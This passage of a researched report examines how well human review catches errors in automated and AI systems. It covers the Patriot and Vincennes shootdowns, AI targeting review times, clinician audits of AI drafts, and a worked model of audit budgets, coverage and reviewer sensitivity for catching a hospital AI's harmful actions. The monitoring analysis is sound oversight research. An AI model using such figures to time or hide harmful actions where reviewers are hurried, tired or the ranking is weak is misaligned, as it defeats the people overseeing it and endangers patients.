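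Even very accurate automation can be dangerous when real threats are rare. Two mistaken shootings in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But if the nine missiles and two aircraft were the only targets the batteries engaged, 18 percent of those targets were friendly aircraft.

According to Kahn and colleagues, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the incidents, and a person confirmed an engagement of a misidentified object. They attribute this to automation bias, which they say the Army had encouraged. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, critics described the training as rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it.

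Automation bias is only part of the explanation. An operator who distrusted the software could have refused to fire, but she would have had no reliable way to tell the Tornado from a missile. The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The aircraft had not responded to the friend-or-foe query, and the board thought a better view of the wider operation would probably have helped the crew recognise it as friendly.

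The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, and the Army briefing urged crews to run the system manually. More control would help a crew that trusted the software too much, but a crew without independent information would also need better links to other radars, or safe corridors where it could expect friendly aircraft.

### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The sensors of the ship's Aegis system collected accurate data throughout. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a detailed assessment by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman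 of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

While the airliner was in the air, for seven minutes, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats and Captain Will Rogers was also directing two other warships. He had less than five minutes to decide after he learned of the aircraft. The aircraft had taken off from an airfield used by both airlines and the military, was flying towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings.

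Soon after the airliner took off, a crew member announced that it was an F-14 because his equipment had picked up a military identification code. The airliner was not sending that code. The equipment picked up signals from a set distance until someone changed the setting by hand, so it may still have been set to the airfield and detected another aircraft there. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label.

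The captain received correct altitude figures until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. A crew member then began reporting that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. It had actually climbed, and was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. The decision to fire came only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. If they were repeating what they had heard, their agreement was not additional evidence of a descent.

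Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing. Crowe, however, wrote that Aegis had never been able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, and that the sensors had given no clear sign that this one was not an F-14. His account is closer to the event and more specific about the equipment. If he is right, the crew misread the aircraft's altitude but did not ignore a correct identification, because they had to infer what the aircraft was from ambiguous clues.

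Crowe also argued that the mistakes probably did not change the outcome. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. On that view, more careful checking on board would not have saved the passengers, because the crew had to assume that any aircraft they could not identify in time was hostile.

Nobody can test that claim, and Crowe was assessing forces for which he shared responsibility. He also recommended that officers confirm reports that arrive just before a decision to fire, such as a report that an aircraft is descending. The investigation faulted one officer for not adequately checking the information he passed to the captain. A correct report that the aircraft was climbing might have given the captain a reason to hesitate, though he had only seconds left.

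### What failed in each case

| | Patriot, 2003 | Vincennes, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation and sensors | Software classified aircraft as missiles; friend-or-foe equipment performed poorly | Radar data were accurate; the identification equipment may have picked up another aircraft |
| Display and controls | Displays suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft | Large screen gave no direct sign of climb or descent; operators had to move the identification setting by hand |
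| Training and procedure | Drills taught crews to trust the software | Officers passed on critical reports without confirming them |
| Human judgement | Crews accepted wrong classifications | Crew members misreported the altitude and accepted the F-14 label |

To check their systems better, Patriot crews needed a way to discover that their software was wrong, while the crew of the Vincennes needed to read their system's data correctly. A direct indication of "ascending" or "descending", which Crowe thought the Navy should examine, would have helped the Vincennes crew more than general suspicion of automation.

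Kahn and colleagues use the two systems to argue that organisations can make automation bias more or less likely. The Army favoured automatic operation, while the Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a single object and stressed in training that equipment could fail. The contrast is plausible, but it can't establish which approach is safer, because the researchers compare very few accidents, in different wars and fifteen years apart, and don't count how many decisions each service got right.

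A US Navy training manual published in 1991, three years after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, warns that friend-or-foe equipment may malfunction. But it also tells crews to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they cannot get the correct response. A crew following that rule could fire on an airliner even if it was sceptical of its equipment.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that by the time a system is in the field, its design has largely determined the conditions for meaningful oversight. It calls for certification before the military awards a contract. Both cases partly support this argument, because no operator could repair Patriot's identification equipment during a war. But the Army and Navy used similar technology differently, and a commander can change a default mode or a training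 drill without waiting for a new weapon. Certification would also need to cover those choices.

### Experiments on automated advice

Accidents are a poor guide to how often operators miss errors, because the errors they catch don't lead to inquiries. Experiments can count both missed and caught errors, but hardly any have tested automation bias in military personnel.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a survey experiment on automation bias in the general public, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias was highest among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most.

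If the pattern holds for operators, a short introduction to AI could leave them more trusting than no introduction. But the study compared people who already differed in their knowledge, and those who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways too. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser also affected the answers. Participants were not working with a crew, risking their careers or facing an incoming missile.

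Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, argued in 2004 that high levels of automation are unsuitable for time-critical command decisions. She reasoned that conditions change in ways a decision aid's designers did not foresee, and that people under time pressure tend to accept the aid's answer anyway. Leaving the final choice to a person doesn't solve this if the software presents only one recommendation.

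In a 2007 experiment, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain measured how many automated weapons one person could handle. Forty-two US Navy personnel monitored 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they performed significantly worse on three separate measures and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance deteriorates once operators are busy more than about 70 percent of the time, and pointed to a similar decline among air traffic controllers handling 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

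The decline appeared in people who had only one job and knew that someone was measuring their performance. A doctor who audits orders between patients might reach her limit with fewer cases, although her cases, unlike theirs, do not move.

### How many vehicles can one operator supervise?

Researchers who study robots estimate an operator's capacity with a quantity called fan-out, the number of similar vehicles that one person can keep working:

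*fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must attend to it before she can leave it alone again. If a drone can fly for nine minutes unattended and then needs three minutes of her attention, she can look after three other drones while it flies. The fan-out, or the total number of drones she can handle, is therefore 9/3 + 1 = 4.

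This is an upper limit because it assumes that the operator is always busy and that no two drones need her at once. She also has to recall what each drone was doing when she returns to it. Adding waiting time to interaction time gives a more realistic figure. With an extra minute and a half of delay per visit, the fan-out falls to 9/4.5 + 1 = 3.

Keeping her below the 70 percent limit further reduces the number of drones she can supervise to two, half the number that the formula allows. Each drone needs three minutes of attention in every twelve, so two drones would keep her busy 50 percent of the time and three would keep her busy 75 percent of the time.

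Cummings and Paul Mitchell found gaps of a similar size in a 2008 study of people supervising simulated drones. Including waiting times lowered the estimated capacity by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators took time to notice that a drone needed them. The estimate fell by 36 percent even when the drones acted unless the operator objected, an arrangement that spares the operator most of the routine work. Those reductions would cut a nominal fan-out of four drones to about 1.3 and 2.6.

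Better automation raises fan-out, the number of machines one person can keep running, by extending neglect time. If the drone could fly unattended for 27 minutes, one operator could supposedly supervise ten. She would then spend a tenth of her time on each drone instead of a quarter, and one that went wrong just after she left it could continue for 27 minutes before she returned. An operator can reach a high fan-out while missing most of the machines' errors.

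The same calculation applies to software agents that stop for approval. If each agent works for nine minutes and then needs three minutes of checking, one reviewer can supervise at most four agents, provided that three minutes is enough to judge the work. If she cuts each check to one minute, the formula gives ten agents, although her judgement may be much worse.

### What is public about AI-assisted targeting

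Armed forces now use AI to find and rank possible targets, so the number of recommendations can grow much faster than the number of reviewers. The most specific figures on how long people spend reviewing each target are from 2024, and none comes from a trial that measured reviewers' accuracy.

Emelia Probasco described how the American military's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven Smart System, software that combines battlefield data and helps staff choose targets. A cell of about 20 people using it had nearly matched the performance of one that employed some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps' goal was to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to select or dismiss a target. At that rate, if all 20 people did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, or 36 seconds from each of two people. These figures are based on a goal, so they don't show how long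 reviews took in combat.

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers as saying that they spent about 20 seconds on each person that a system called Lavender marked as a militant. They said they mainly checked that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists and said its software was a tool for analysts, who must examine each target independently.

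The claims conflict, and outsiders can't check the records. If the officers' account is accurate, though, the length of the review was only part of the problem. Checking a target's sex can reveal that the system has marked a woman by mistake, but not that it has mistaken a male civilian for a militant. Reviewers would have missed nearly all errors of the second kind even if they had taken an hour.

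In April 2026 the American military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that a person initiates actions in current systems, and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would shift the human role from approving actions towards vetoing them. The doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It warns against relying too much on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the Bloomberg report.

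A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That would be true whether the person spent ten minutes or ten seconds on a decision. The statement doesn't include how many recommendations each reviewer receives or what share they reject. Even a rejection rate would be incomplete evidence of how well reviewers check the system, as override rates are for hospital alerts.

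The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for ten Pentagon AI projects, including systems that identify targets automatically. Three of the ten did not know whether their project would be continuously monitored after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The sample was small, drawn from more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Monitoring a system's overall performance is different from reviewing each recommendation, but without it an armed force would struggle to learn how many errors its reviewers miss.

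### The American rule on human judgement

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, a Defense Department policy on autonomy in weapons that dates from 2012 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*). The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (AP, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It also requires the people who authorise or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone, reporting for the department, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

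"Appropriate" can describe very different arrangements. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that human judgement requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander could therefore exercise judgement by choosing the area and the type of target in advance. That decision is not an audit in the sense used for hospital review, and nobody might examine the individual engagements that follow.

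On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the rule within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also reports the resulting early September deadline, but the department does not appear to have published a new version. A Senate committee has approved separate rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), although a committee vote does not make them law.

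The directive also concerns weapons, while much of the new software only recommends targets. CSIS proposes treating the whole process, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which it notes would require a new definition. Without that definition, a system could recommend targets so quickly that the person formally responsible for each strike has too little time to examine it.

### Operators and clinicians compared

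| | Operators | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Drills on a particular system | Long medical training, often little on the AI tool |
| Dedicated time | Monitoring is usually the main duty | Review competes with patients and other work |
| Authority | Rules of engagement and chain of command | Usually free to refuse an order, though sometimes at a personal cost |
| Feedback on errors | Exercises and recordings; few real attacks | Test results and patients' progress, often late or ambiguous |
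| Time pressure | Seconds or minutes in an attack | Often minutes per case, with longer to reverse many orders |

Operators' specific training should help them, but how much it helps depends on what they practise. Patriot crews drilled regularly and learned from their drills to trust the software. Exercises in which most of the targets are hostile also give crews little practice in recognising friendly aircraft that the system has misclassified. Doctors at least learn from their ordinary work what a healthy patient or a reasonable prescription looks like.

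Operators may have hours to check a quiet display but lose that time in an emergency, when checking matters most. The crew of the Vincennes faced a gunboat battle, a helicopter under attack and an approaching airliner within the same few minutes. A hospital can sometimes postpone an audit or send it to another doctor, but a ship's crew can't delay an approaching aircraft and can only get extra help from people already on board.

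Captain Rogers could have held his fire, and Patriot operators could halt an engagement, so a lack of formal authority was not the main obstacle in either accident. The officer who suggested that Flight 655 might be an airliner had neither the evidence nor the time to persuade his colleagues. By contrast, a junior doctor who doubts an order can often check the patient's record and come back with a reason.

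The operators' greatest weakness is probably that they get little feedback. In 2003 about 60 Patriot batteries faced only nine missiles in 30 days, so most crews could have finished the war without learning whether they would recognise a real one. Exercises can give crews more cases, and instructors can use recorded data to show them what they missed. But Patriot's identification problem had shown up in exercises before the war, and the Army sent the batteries to Iraq without solving it.

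## How many harmful actions would a realistic amount of human review catch?

The number of harmful actions that human review would catch depends on the audit budget, coverage and sensitivity. The audit budget is the easiest to estimate because several studies have timed clinicians checking AI-written notes and messages.

### How long does a review take?

O'Kane and colleagues found few measurements of editing time, and their average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note comes from two simulation studies. Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, timed nine primary care physicians in Toronto. Each saw four patients played by researchers, writing the notes themselves for two visits and using an AI scribe for the other two. With the scribe, they took an average of 209 seconds (about three and a half minutes)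 after the visit to review, edit and file the note, compared with 155 seconds to finish a note of their own. The difference could be due to chance (P = 0.06), but the time with the scribe is fairly close to the 4.5-minute average.

Murray and colleagues' main result is that the scribe cut documentation time by 69 percent. This measure includes typing, handwriting and pasting, but not the time physicians spent reading the draft. Visits were only about a minute shorter overall, and that difference could be due to chance. A hospital that planned its staffing around the 69 percent figure would leave too little time for review.

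Clinicians seem to work faster outside the laboratory. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) used computer logs to time 122 physicians in San Diego as they answered patients' messages. The 52 who had volunteered to receive AI drafts typically read for about 30 seconds before starting a reply and took a little over a minute to complete it. Access to the drafts increased reading time by 21.8 percent (confidence interval 5.2 to 41.0 percent) but did not significantly change reply time. Reading and replying to a typical message together took about a third of the 4.5 minutes.

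A physician can probably read a message and a short draft in 30 seconds, but she would struggle to check the draft against the patient's record in that time. Longer texts take more time just to read. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates from average reading speeds that reading 248 AI-drafted notes once, without comparing them with anything, would take 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds per note.

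In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth (2026) examined how much work an AI draft leaves for the clinician. They collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care clinicians, used 144,000 to train language models, and took their test cases from the rest. For each test message, another language model estimated how much a clinician would have to add to and delete from an AI draft to match a clinician's reply.

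Three small models without special training drafted replies to one set of 300 messages. About 7 percent of the drafts' content matched the expert's replies, and the drafts covered 26 percent of what the expert had written. To send the expert's reply, a clinician would have to delete most of the draft and write about three quarters of the reply herself. This probably overstates the work, because she might accept a draft that differs from what she would have written.

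According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, physicians may spend more time editing AI-drafted replies to patients than they would writing their own. The researchers inferred this from the amount of editing and left measuring the time to future work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says colleagues save about 25 percent of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft helps substantially only if doctors edit less than 30 percent of it.

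Some edits also require more thought than correcting a sentence. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug reported constant nausea, and the AI's draft suggested that the drug might require a change in diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. The physician had to think through the case from scratch, which takes about as long with a draft as without one. If careful review regularly takes as long as doing the work, a hospital saves time with AI only by reviewing less carefully or reviewing fewer cases.

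Reviewers can also spend much of their available time on output that nobody needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) covers 75 health professionals at a New York health system. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that received no response, and staff used only 19.4 percent of the drafts. Staff did answer messages 6.76 percent faster with the drafts.

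The study covered more than 55,000 messages, according to NYU Stern, so about 44,000 drafts were for messages that nobody answered. If clinicians took five seconds to look at and dismiss each of these drafts, they would spend 61 hours in total, enough time for about 800 audits of 4.5 minutes each. Nobody measured how many of the drafts clinicians looked at.

A two-month pilot of another AI scribe gives an idea of how much formal auditing busy clinicians do. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that 31 physicians used the scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7 percent, for errors and possible harm. That is about 11 evaluations per physician, even though the project was meant to make evaluation efficient.

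### Limits on alarms in industry

Chemical plants and power stations have written limits on how many alarms one operator should receive. The best known are in EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Under EEMUA 191, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable in normal operation, while more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. Under ISA-18.2, about six alarms an hour is acceptable and about twelve is the most an operator can manage.

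Hospital wards can easily exceed these limits on attention. In the larger Philadelphia study of bedside monitors, each child's monitor alone produced about 20 alarms an hour, which is more than the maximum for an industrial operator.

An auditor who spends 4.5 minutes on each case and never pauses completes about 13 an hour, slightly above the ISA-18.2 maximum for alarms. The comparison is rough, because a plant operator also has to run the plant between alarms and can deal with many alarms in less than 4.5 minutes. A hospital that limited its auditors to six cases an hour would need more than 13 hours of staff time for 80 audits, compared with six hours if they worked without pauses. Such a limit controls the workload but doesn't guarantee that the operator or auditor makes the right decision.

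### A threshold set by the staff's workload

Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, considered its reviewers' workload when it designed the Advance Alert Monitor for its hospitals in Northern California. The software uses patients' records to estimate the risk that, within the next 12 hours, someone on a ward will die there or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care. *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (Dummett, Adams and colleagues, 2016) describes how staff organised the pilot, which began at two hospitals in November 2013.

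The hospitals agreed in advance to set the alert threshold at a risk of 8 percent. At that threshold, the software had a specificity of 98 percent and a sensitivity of only 25 percent, and staff had to evaluate 10 to 12 patients for each true case. Clinicians considered this workload acceptable. A lower threshold would have found more of the patients who were about to deteriorate, but staff would have had to evaluate many more who were not.

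These figures fit a base rate of about 0.8 percent. In 1,000 risk calculations, about 8 would be for patients about to deteriorate. The software would flag 2 of these and about 20 of the other 992, so staff would evaluate about 22 patients to find 2. Staff would have to notice the other 6 through ordinary care, and the hospitals kept all their usual procedures for calling for help.

Each alert also required work besides judging the patient's condition. A nurse from the rapid-response team, which handles emergencies on the wards, took new vital signs and informed the doctor, who reviewed the chart again and examined the patient. Both then had to document what they had done. The first template for the doctors' notes was a full checklist, which annoyed doctors who already knew the patient, and the team went through more than 30 versions before settling on a short one. Soon after the launch,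 an alert about a patient who had just left intensive care revealed that the hospital had no rule on which doctors were responsible for such patients. An audit budget based only on decision time would omit all this work.

Kaiser Permanente changed the arrangement when it extended the system to its other 19 hospitals between 2016 and 2019. In the pilot, the software updated the scores every six hours, and ward staff could see them. In the later version, it calculated them hourly, and specially trained remote nurses received the alerts. Hospital staff didn't see the alerts directly, which was meant to prevent alert fatigue. A remote nurse reviewed the patient's chart and then contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who had no regular patients. That nurse assessed the patient and called the physician.

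Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) report in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* that the 8 percent threshold produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients, with a sensitivity of 49 percent, about twice the pilot's figure. Hourly calculation gives the software more chances to flag a patient, which may explain part of the difference, but the two papers may also have counted cases differently. By either figure, at least half of the deteriorating patients never triggered an alert.

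Escobar and colleagues compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient reached the alert threshold before the hospital had the system. Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 15.8 percent of the first group and 20.4 percent of the second had died. After adjustment for illness, age, trends over time and other factors, the risk of death was 16 percent lower with the system (confidence interval 10 to 22 percent). The researchers estimate that the system prevented about 520 deaths a year (range 209 to 831).

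The study was not a randomised trial. Three hospitals with high expected numbers of deaths and transfers got the system first, in random order, and practical and geographic considerations determined the order of the other 16. The comparison group also included patients from the year before the first hospital started. Patients who never triggered an alert had slightly fewer intensive care admissions after the system arrived, which suggests that something other than the alerts may also have changed. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant changes in treatment that could explain the lower mortality, and they acknowledge that a broader change in hospital culture could be responsible.

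The paper also cites a smaller randomised trial in which similar alerts shortened hospital stays but didn't reduce deaths. In another study it cites, frontline nurses largely ignored an automated score that produced too many alerts, and patients did no better. Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses may have kept alerts from being ignored by screening them first, but no study has tested the same software with and without that screening.

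The most useful lesson for a safety plan is that staff can work with alerts that are wrong about nine times in ten, provided there are few of them and someone has time to respond. The outcome study doesn't show how often the nurses judged flagged patients correctly, so it can't be used to estimate the sensitivity of human review. The software also recalculated each patient's risk every hour, so it could flag a patient it had missed at first, whereas a harmful order may take effect before anyone gets a second chance to notice it.

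### A worked example

Suppose an AI system in a hospital takes 2,000 actions a day, 4 of them harmful. Staff have six hours a day for audits, enough for 80 reviews of 4.5 minutes each. They recognise 60 percent of the harmful actions they review, and can always stop the ones they recognise. All of these inputs are assumptions, including that checking an action takes as long as editing a note.

If staff choose the 80 actions at random, coverage is 80/2,000, or 4 percent. They catch 4 × 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.096 harmful actions a day, about one every ten days. Suppose instead that screening software ranks the actions by how suspicious they look and places 70 percent of the harmful ones in the top 80. The same staff then catch 4 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 1.68 a day, more than 17 times as many.

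The hospital might try to catch more by having staff do 160 reviews in the same six hours, at two and a quarter minutes each. Suppose the longer list includes 80 percent of the harmful actions, but haste reduces sensitivity to 35 percent. Staff would then catch 4 × 0.8 × 0.35 = 1.12 harmful actions a day, a third fewer than with 80 careful reviews.

| Arrangement | Reviews a day | Coverage | Sensitivity | Caught a day | Not caught |
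|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 80 | 4% | 60% | 0.096 | 3.904 |
| Random choice, hurried | 160 | 8% | 35% | 0.112 | 3.888 |
| Most suspicious first | 80 | 70% | 60% | 1.68 | 2.32 |
| Most suspicious first, hurried | 160 | 80% | 35% | 1.12 | 2.88 |
| Every action | 2,000 | 100% | 60% | 2.4 | 1.6 |

Hurrying helps slightly when staff choose actions at random, because twice as many reviews cover twice as many harmful actions. It helps less the better the software ranks actions for review. With a ranked list, the second 80 reviews add only 10 percentage points of coverage, because the first 80 already include most of the harmful actions that the software can identify. Reviewing the longer list is worthwhile only if sensitivity stays above 52.5 percent (1.68/3.2).

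Reviewing every action would take 150 hours a day, or 25 people reviewing for six hours each. At the assumed sensitivity, they would still miss 1.6 harmful actions a day. Two people splitting the 80 ranked reviews would catch 70 percent as many harmful actions as the 25 reviewers.

That comparison assumes the ranking covers 70 percent of the harmful actions, which may be optimistic. The Advance Alert Monitor identified 25 to 49 percent of the patients who were about to deteriorate, even with data on more than 19,000 earlier cases available to its developers. At that coverage, the hospital would catch 0.6 to 1.2 harmful actions a day. Software that screens AI actions might do better or worse, since it would look for a different kind of problem.

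Sensitivity has a similar effect. Physicians who edited AI-drafted replies to patients caught about 33 percent of errors. At that rate, staff reviewing the ranked list would catch about 0.9 harmful actions a day. At the 91 percent that professional transcriptionists achieved on dictated notes, they would catch about 2.5. Neither rate comes from people who audit AI actions, so a hospital would have to measure its own reviewers' sensitivity.

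The example also leaves out the time staff spend on false alarms. If reviewers let through 90 percent of harmless actions, they would wrongly flag about 8 of the 77 harmless actions on the ranked list and correctly flag 1.68 harmful ones. If each flag led to ten minutes of phone calls and documentation, handling the flags from all 80 reviews would take about a quarter of the staff's six hours, so they would have time for only about 63 reviews.

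A hospital may care less about how many harmful actions staff catch each day than about how soon they discover a problem, because one confirmed case could be enough to withdraw the system. If staff chose actions to review at random, they would catch their first harmful one after about 42 had occurred, on average, compared with two or three if they used the ranked list. Even a small amount of review can therefore be valuable if the ranking is good and the hospital acts on what staff find, although one or two patients may already have been harmed by then.

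### What happens when reviewers hurry or tire?

The drop from 60 to 35 percent in the hurried arrangement is invented, but radiologists have tested the effect of reading faster. In a 2015 pilot study, *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and about twice as fast. The radiologists missed a major finding in 6 of 60 scans (10 percent) at normal speed and in 16 of 60 (27 percent) at the faster speed.

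If an auditor's sensitivity fell in proportion to the share of scans without a major miss, it would drop from 60 to about 49 percent. The 160 hurried reviews would then catch about 1.56 harmful actions a day, almost as many as the 80 careful ones. So hurrying could do much less harm than the table shows. But the study was small, and reading a scan differs from comparing an order with a patient's record, where a hurried reviewer may skip the comparison.

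Long sessions may also reduce sensitivity. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, more than three times the typical workload of 50. One case can't establish that the workload caused the mistake. They propose FALCON, a method in which software divides cases between an AI system and a person, taking the person's fatigue into account.

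FALCON assumes that accuracy rises during a short warm-up, peaks, and then declines along an S-shaped curve: slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a minimum. After the warm-up, the formula is

*accuracy = minimum + (peak − minimum) / (1 + e^(k(n − m)))*

Here *n* is the number of cases the person has handled in the session, *m* is the number at which the decline is steepest, and *k* sets how steep the decline is. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, accuracy starts at 80 percent, peaks at 95 percent and declines towards 50 percent, with *k* at 0.09 and *m* halfway through the session.

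For a session of 80 cases, that curve gives an accuracy of about 89 percent after 20 cases, 73 percent after 40 and 51 percent by the end. One person reviewing all 80 would be right about 72 percent of the time. Two people reviewing 40 each would be right about 86 percent of the time, with no increase in total working hours. Under this curve, a hospital should also present the most suspicious cases early in the session, after the warm-up.

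These percentages come from the chosen curve, not from measurements of real people. Zhang and colleagues based the curve's general shape on psychological research, but they simulated every human decision in their tests. The simulated person's chance of error depends only on the number of cases handled so far, and each wrong answer is random. Real reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors than obvious ones, and they can recover during a break, whereas FALCON's simulated person recovers only between sessions.

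On four sets of images, FALCON was consistently more accurate than methods that treat human accuracy as constant. If people tire roughly as the curve predicts, this result supports taking fatigue into account. The tests don't show how quickly a doctor's sensitivity declines while she audits orders.

FALCON's remedy for severe fatigue is also unsuitable for a control plan. When the person is too tired to help, the software gives the case to the AI system, which makes sense if the aim is the highest overall accuracy. But in a control plan, people are supposed to be checking the AI system, so this would remove the audit. The hospital would instead have to reject the action or hold it until another reviewer was available.

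### What can a hospital conclude from clean audits?

Suppose the hospital in the worked example reviews 80 randomly chosen actions a day for 30 days and finds nothing harmful. Those 2,400 reviews would take 180 hours of staff time. The result would still be compatible with the assumed rate of four harmful actions a day, so it would not show that the system is safe.

If a share *p* of all actions is harmful and reviewers have sensitivity *s*, each random review finds a harmful action with probability *p × s*. The probability that *n* reviews all find nothing is

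*(1 − p × s)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n × p × s)*

The chance of a completely clean result falls to 5 percent when *n × p × s* is about 3, so the upper 95 percent bound on the harmful share is about 3/(*n × s*). If the harmful share were higher than this, a completely clean result would have less than a 5 percent chance.

For 2,400 reviews with a sensitivity of 60 percent, the bound is 3/(2,400 × 0.6), or 0.21 percent. The assumed rate is 4 in 2,000, or 0.2 percent, so a month without findings doesn't quite exclude it. At that rate, reviewers would find nothing in about one month in 18, even though the system took 120 harmful actions that month.

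A hospital that assumed its reviewers caught every harmful action would calculate an upper bound of 3/2,400, or 0.125 percent, and would wrongly rule out the true rate. With the hurried reviewers' sensitivity of 35 percent, 2,400 clean reviews would give a bound of 0.36 percent, or about seven harmful actions a day. A hospital therefore needs to know its reviewers' sensitivity before it can interpret a clean result, and it could estimate this with seeded test cases.

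If reviewers catch 60 percent of the harmful actions they review, the hospital would need 5,000 reviews that find no harm to lower the bound to 0.1 percent. At 80 reviews a day, that would take about two months. Lowering the bound to 0.01 percent would take 50,000 such reviews, or about 21 months, and the system could still be taking one harmful action every five days.

Small audits provide very little evidence about rare harm. Suppose physicians who never miss an error had found none in a random sample of 356 of the 7,545 AI-drafted notes in the scribe pilot. The upper bound on the error rate would have been 0.84 percent, so as many as 64 of the 7,545 notes could still have contained an error.

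The formula also assumes that staff choose cases at random and that the rate of harm stays constant. A month of 80 ranked reviews a day with no harmful actions found would be much stronger evidence if the ranking really covered 70 percent of the harmful actions, because staff should then have found about 50 of them. But staff would also have found nothing if the software had ranked the harmful actions near the bottom. To tell which happened, the hospital would have to use some of its reviews on randomly chosen actions. At 10 of the 80 reviews a day, it would take eight months to complete 2,400 random reviews, and an update to the AI system during that time could make the earlier reviews irrelevant.

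## Which ways of organising review make it more reliable?

A hospital that can't hire more reviewers can still change how its current ones work. It can warn them when the AI's advice is doubtful, tell them who is responsible, have them form a view before they see the AI's, assign two people to a case, or give the riskiest cases more time. Researchers have tested most of these changes, but usually by counting right answers or detected cancers. Few trials measured how often reviewers caught the AI's mistakes.

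### Warning the reviewer about doubtful advice

A nudge changes how information appears to steer people's choices without restricting them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted on 2 June. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrialsFinder, physicians needed at least 10 hours of training in using language models to take part.

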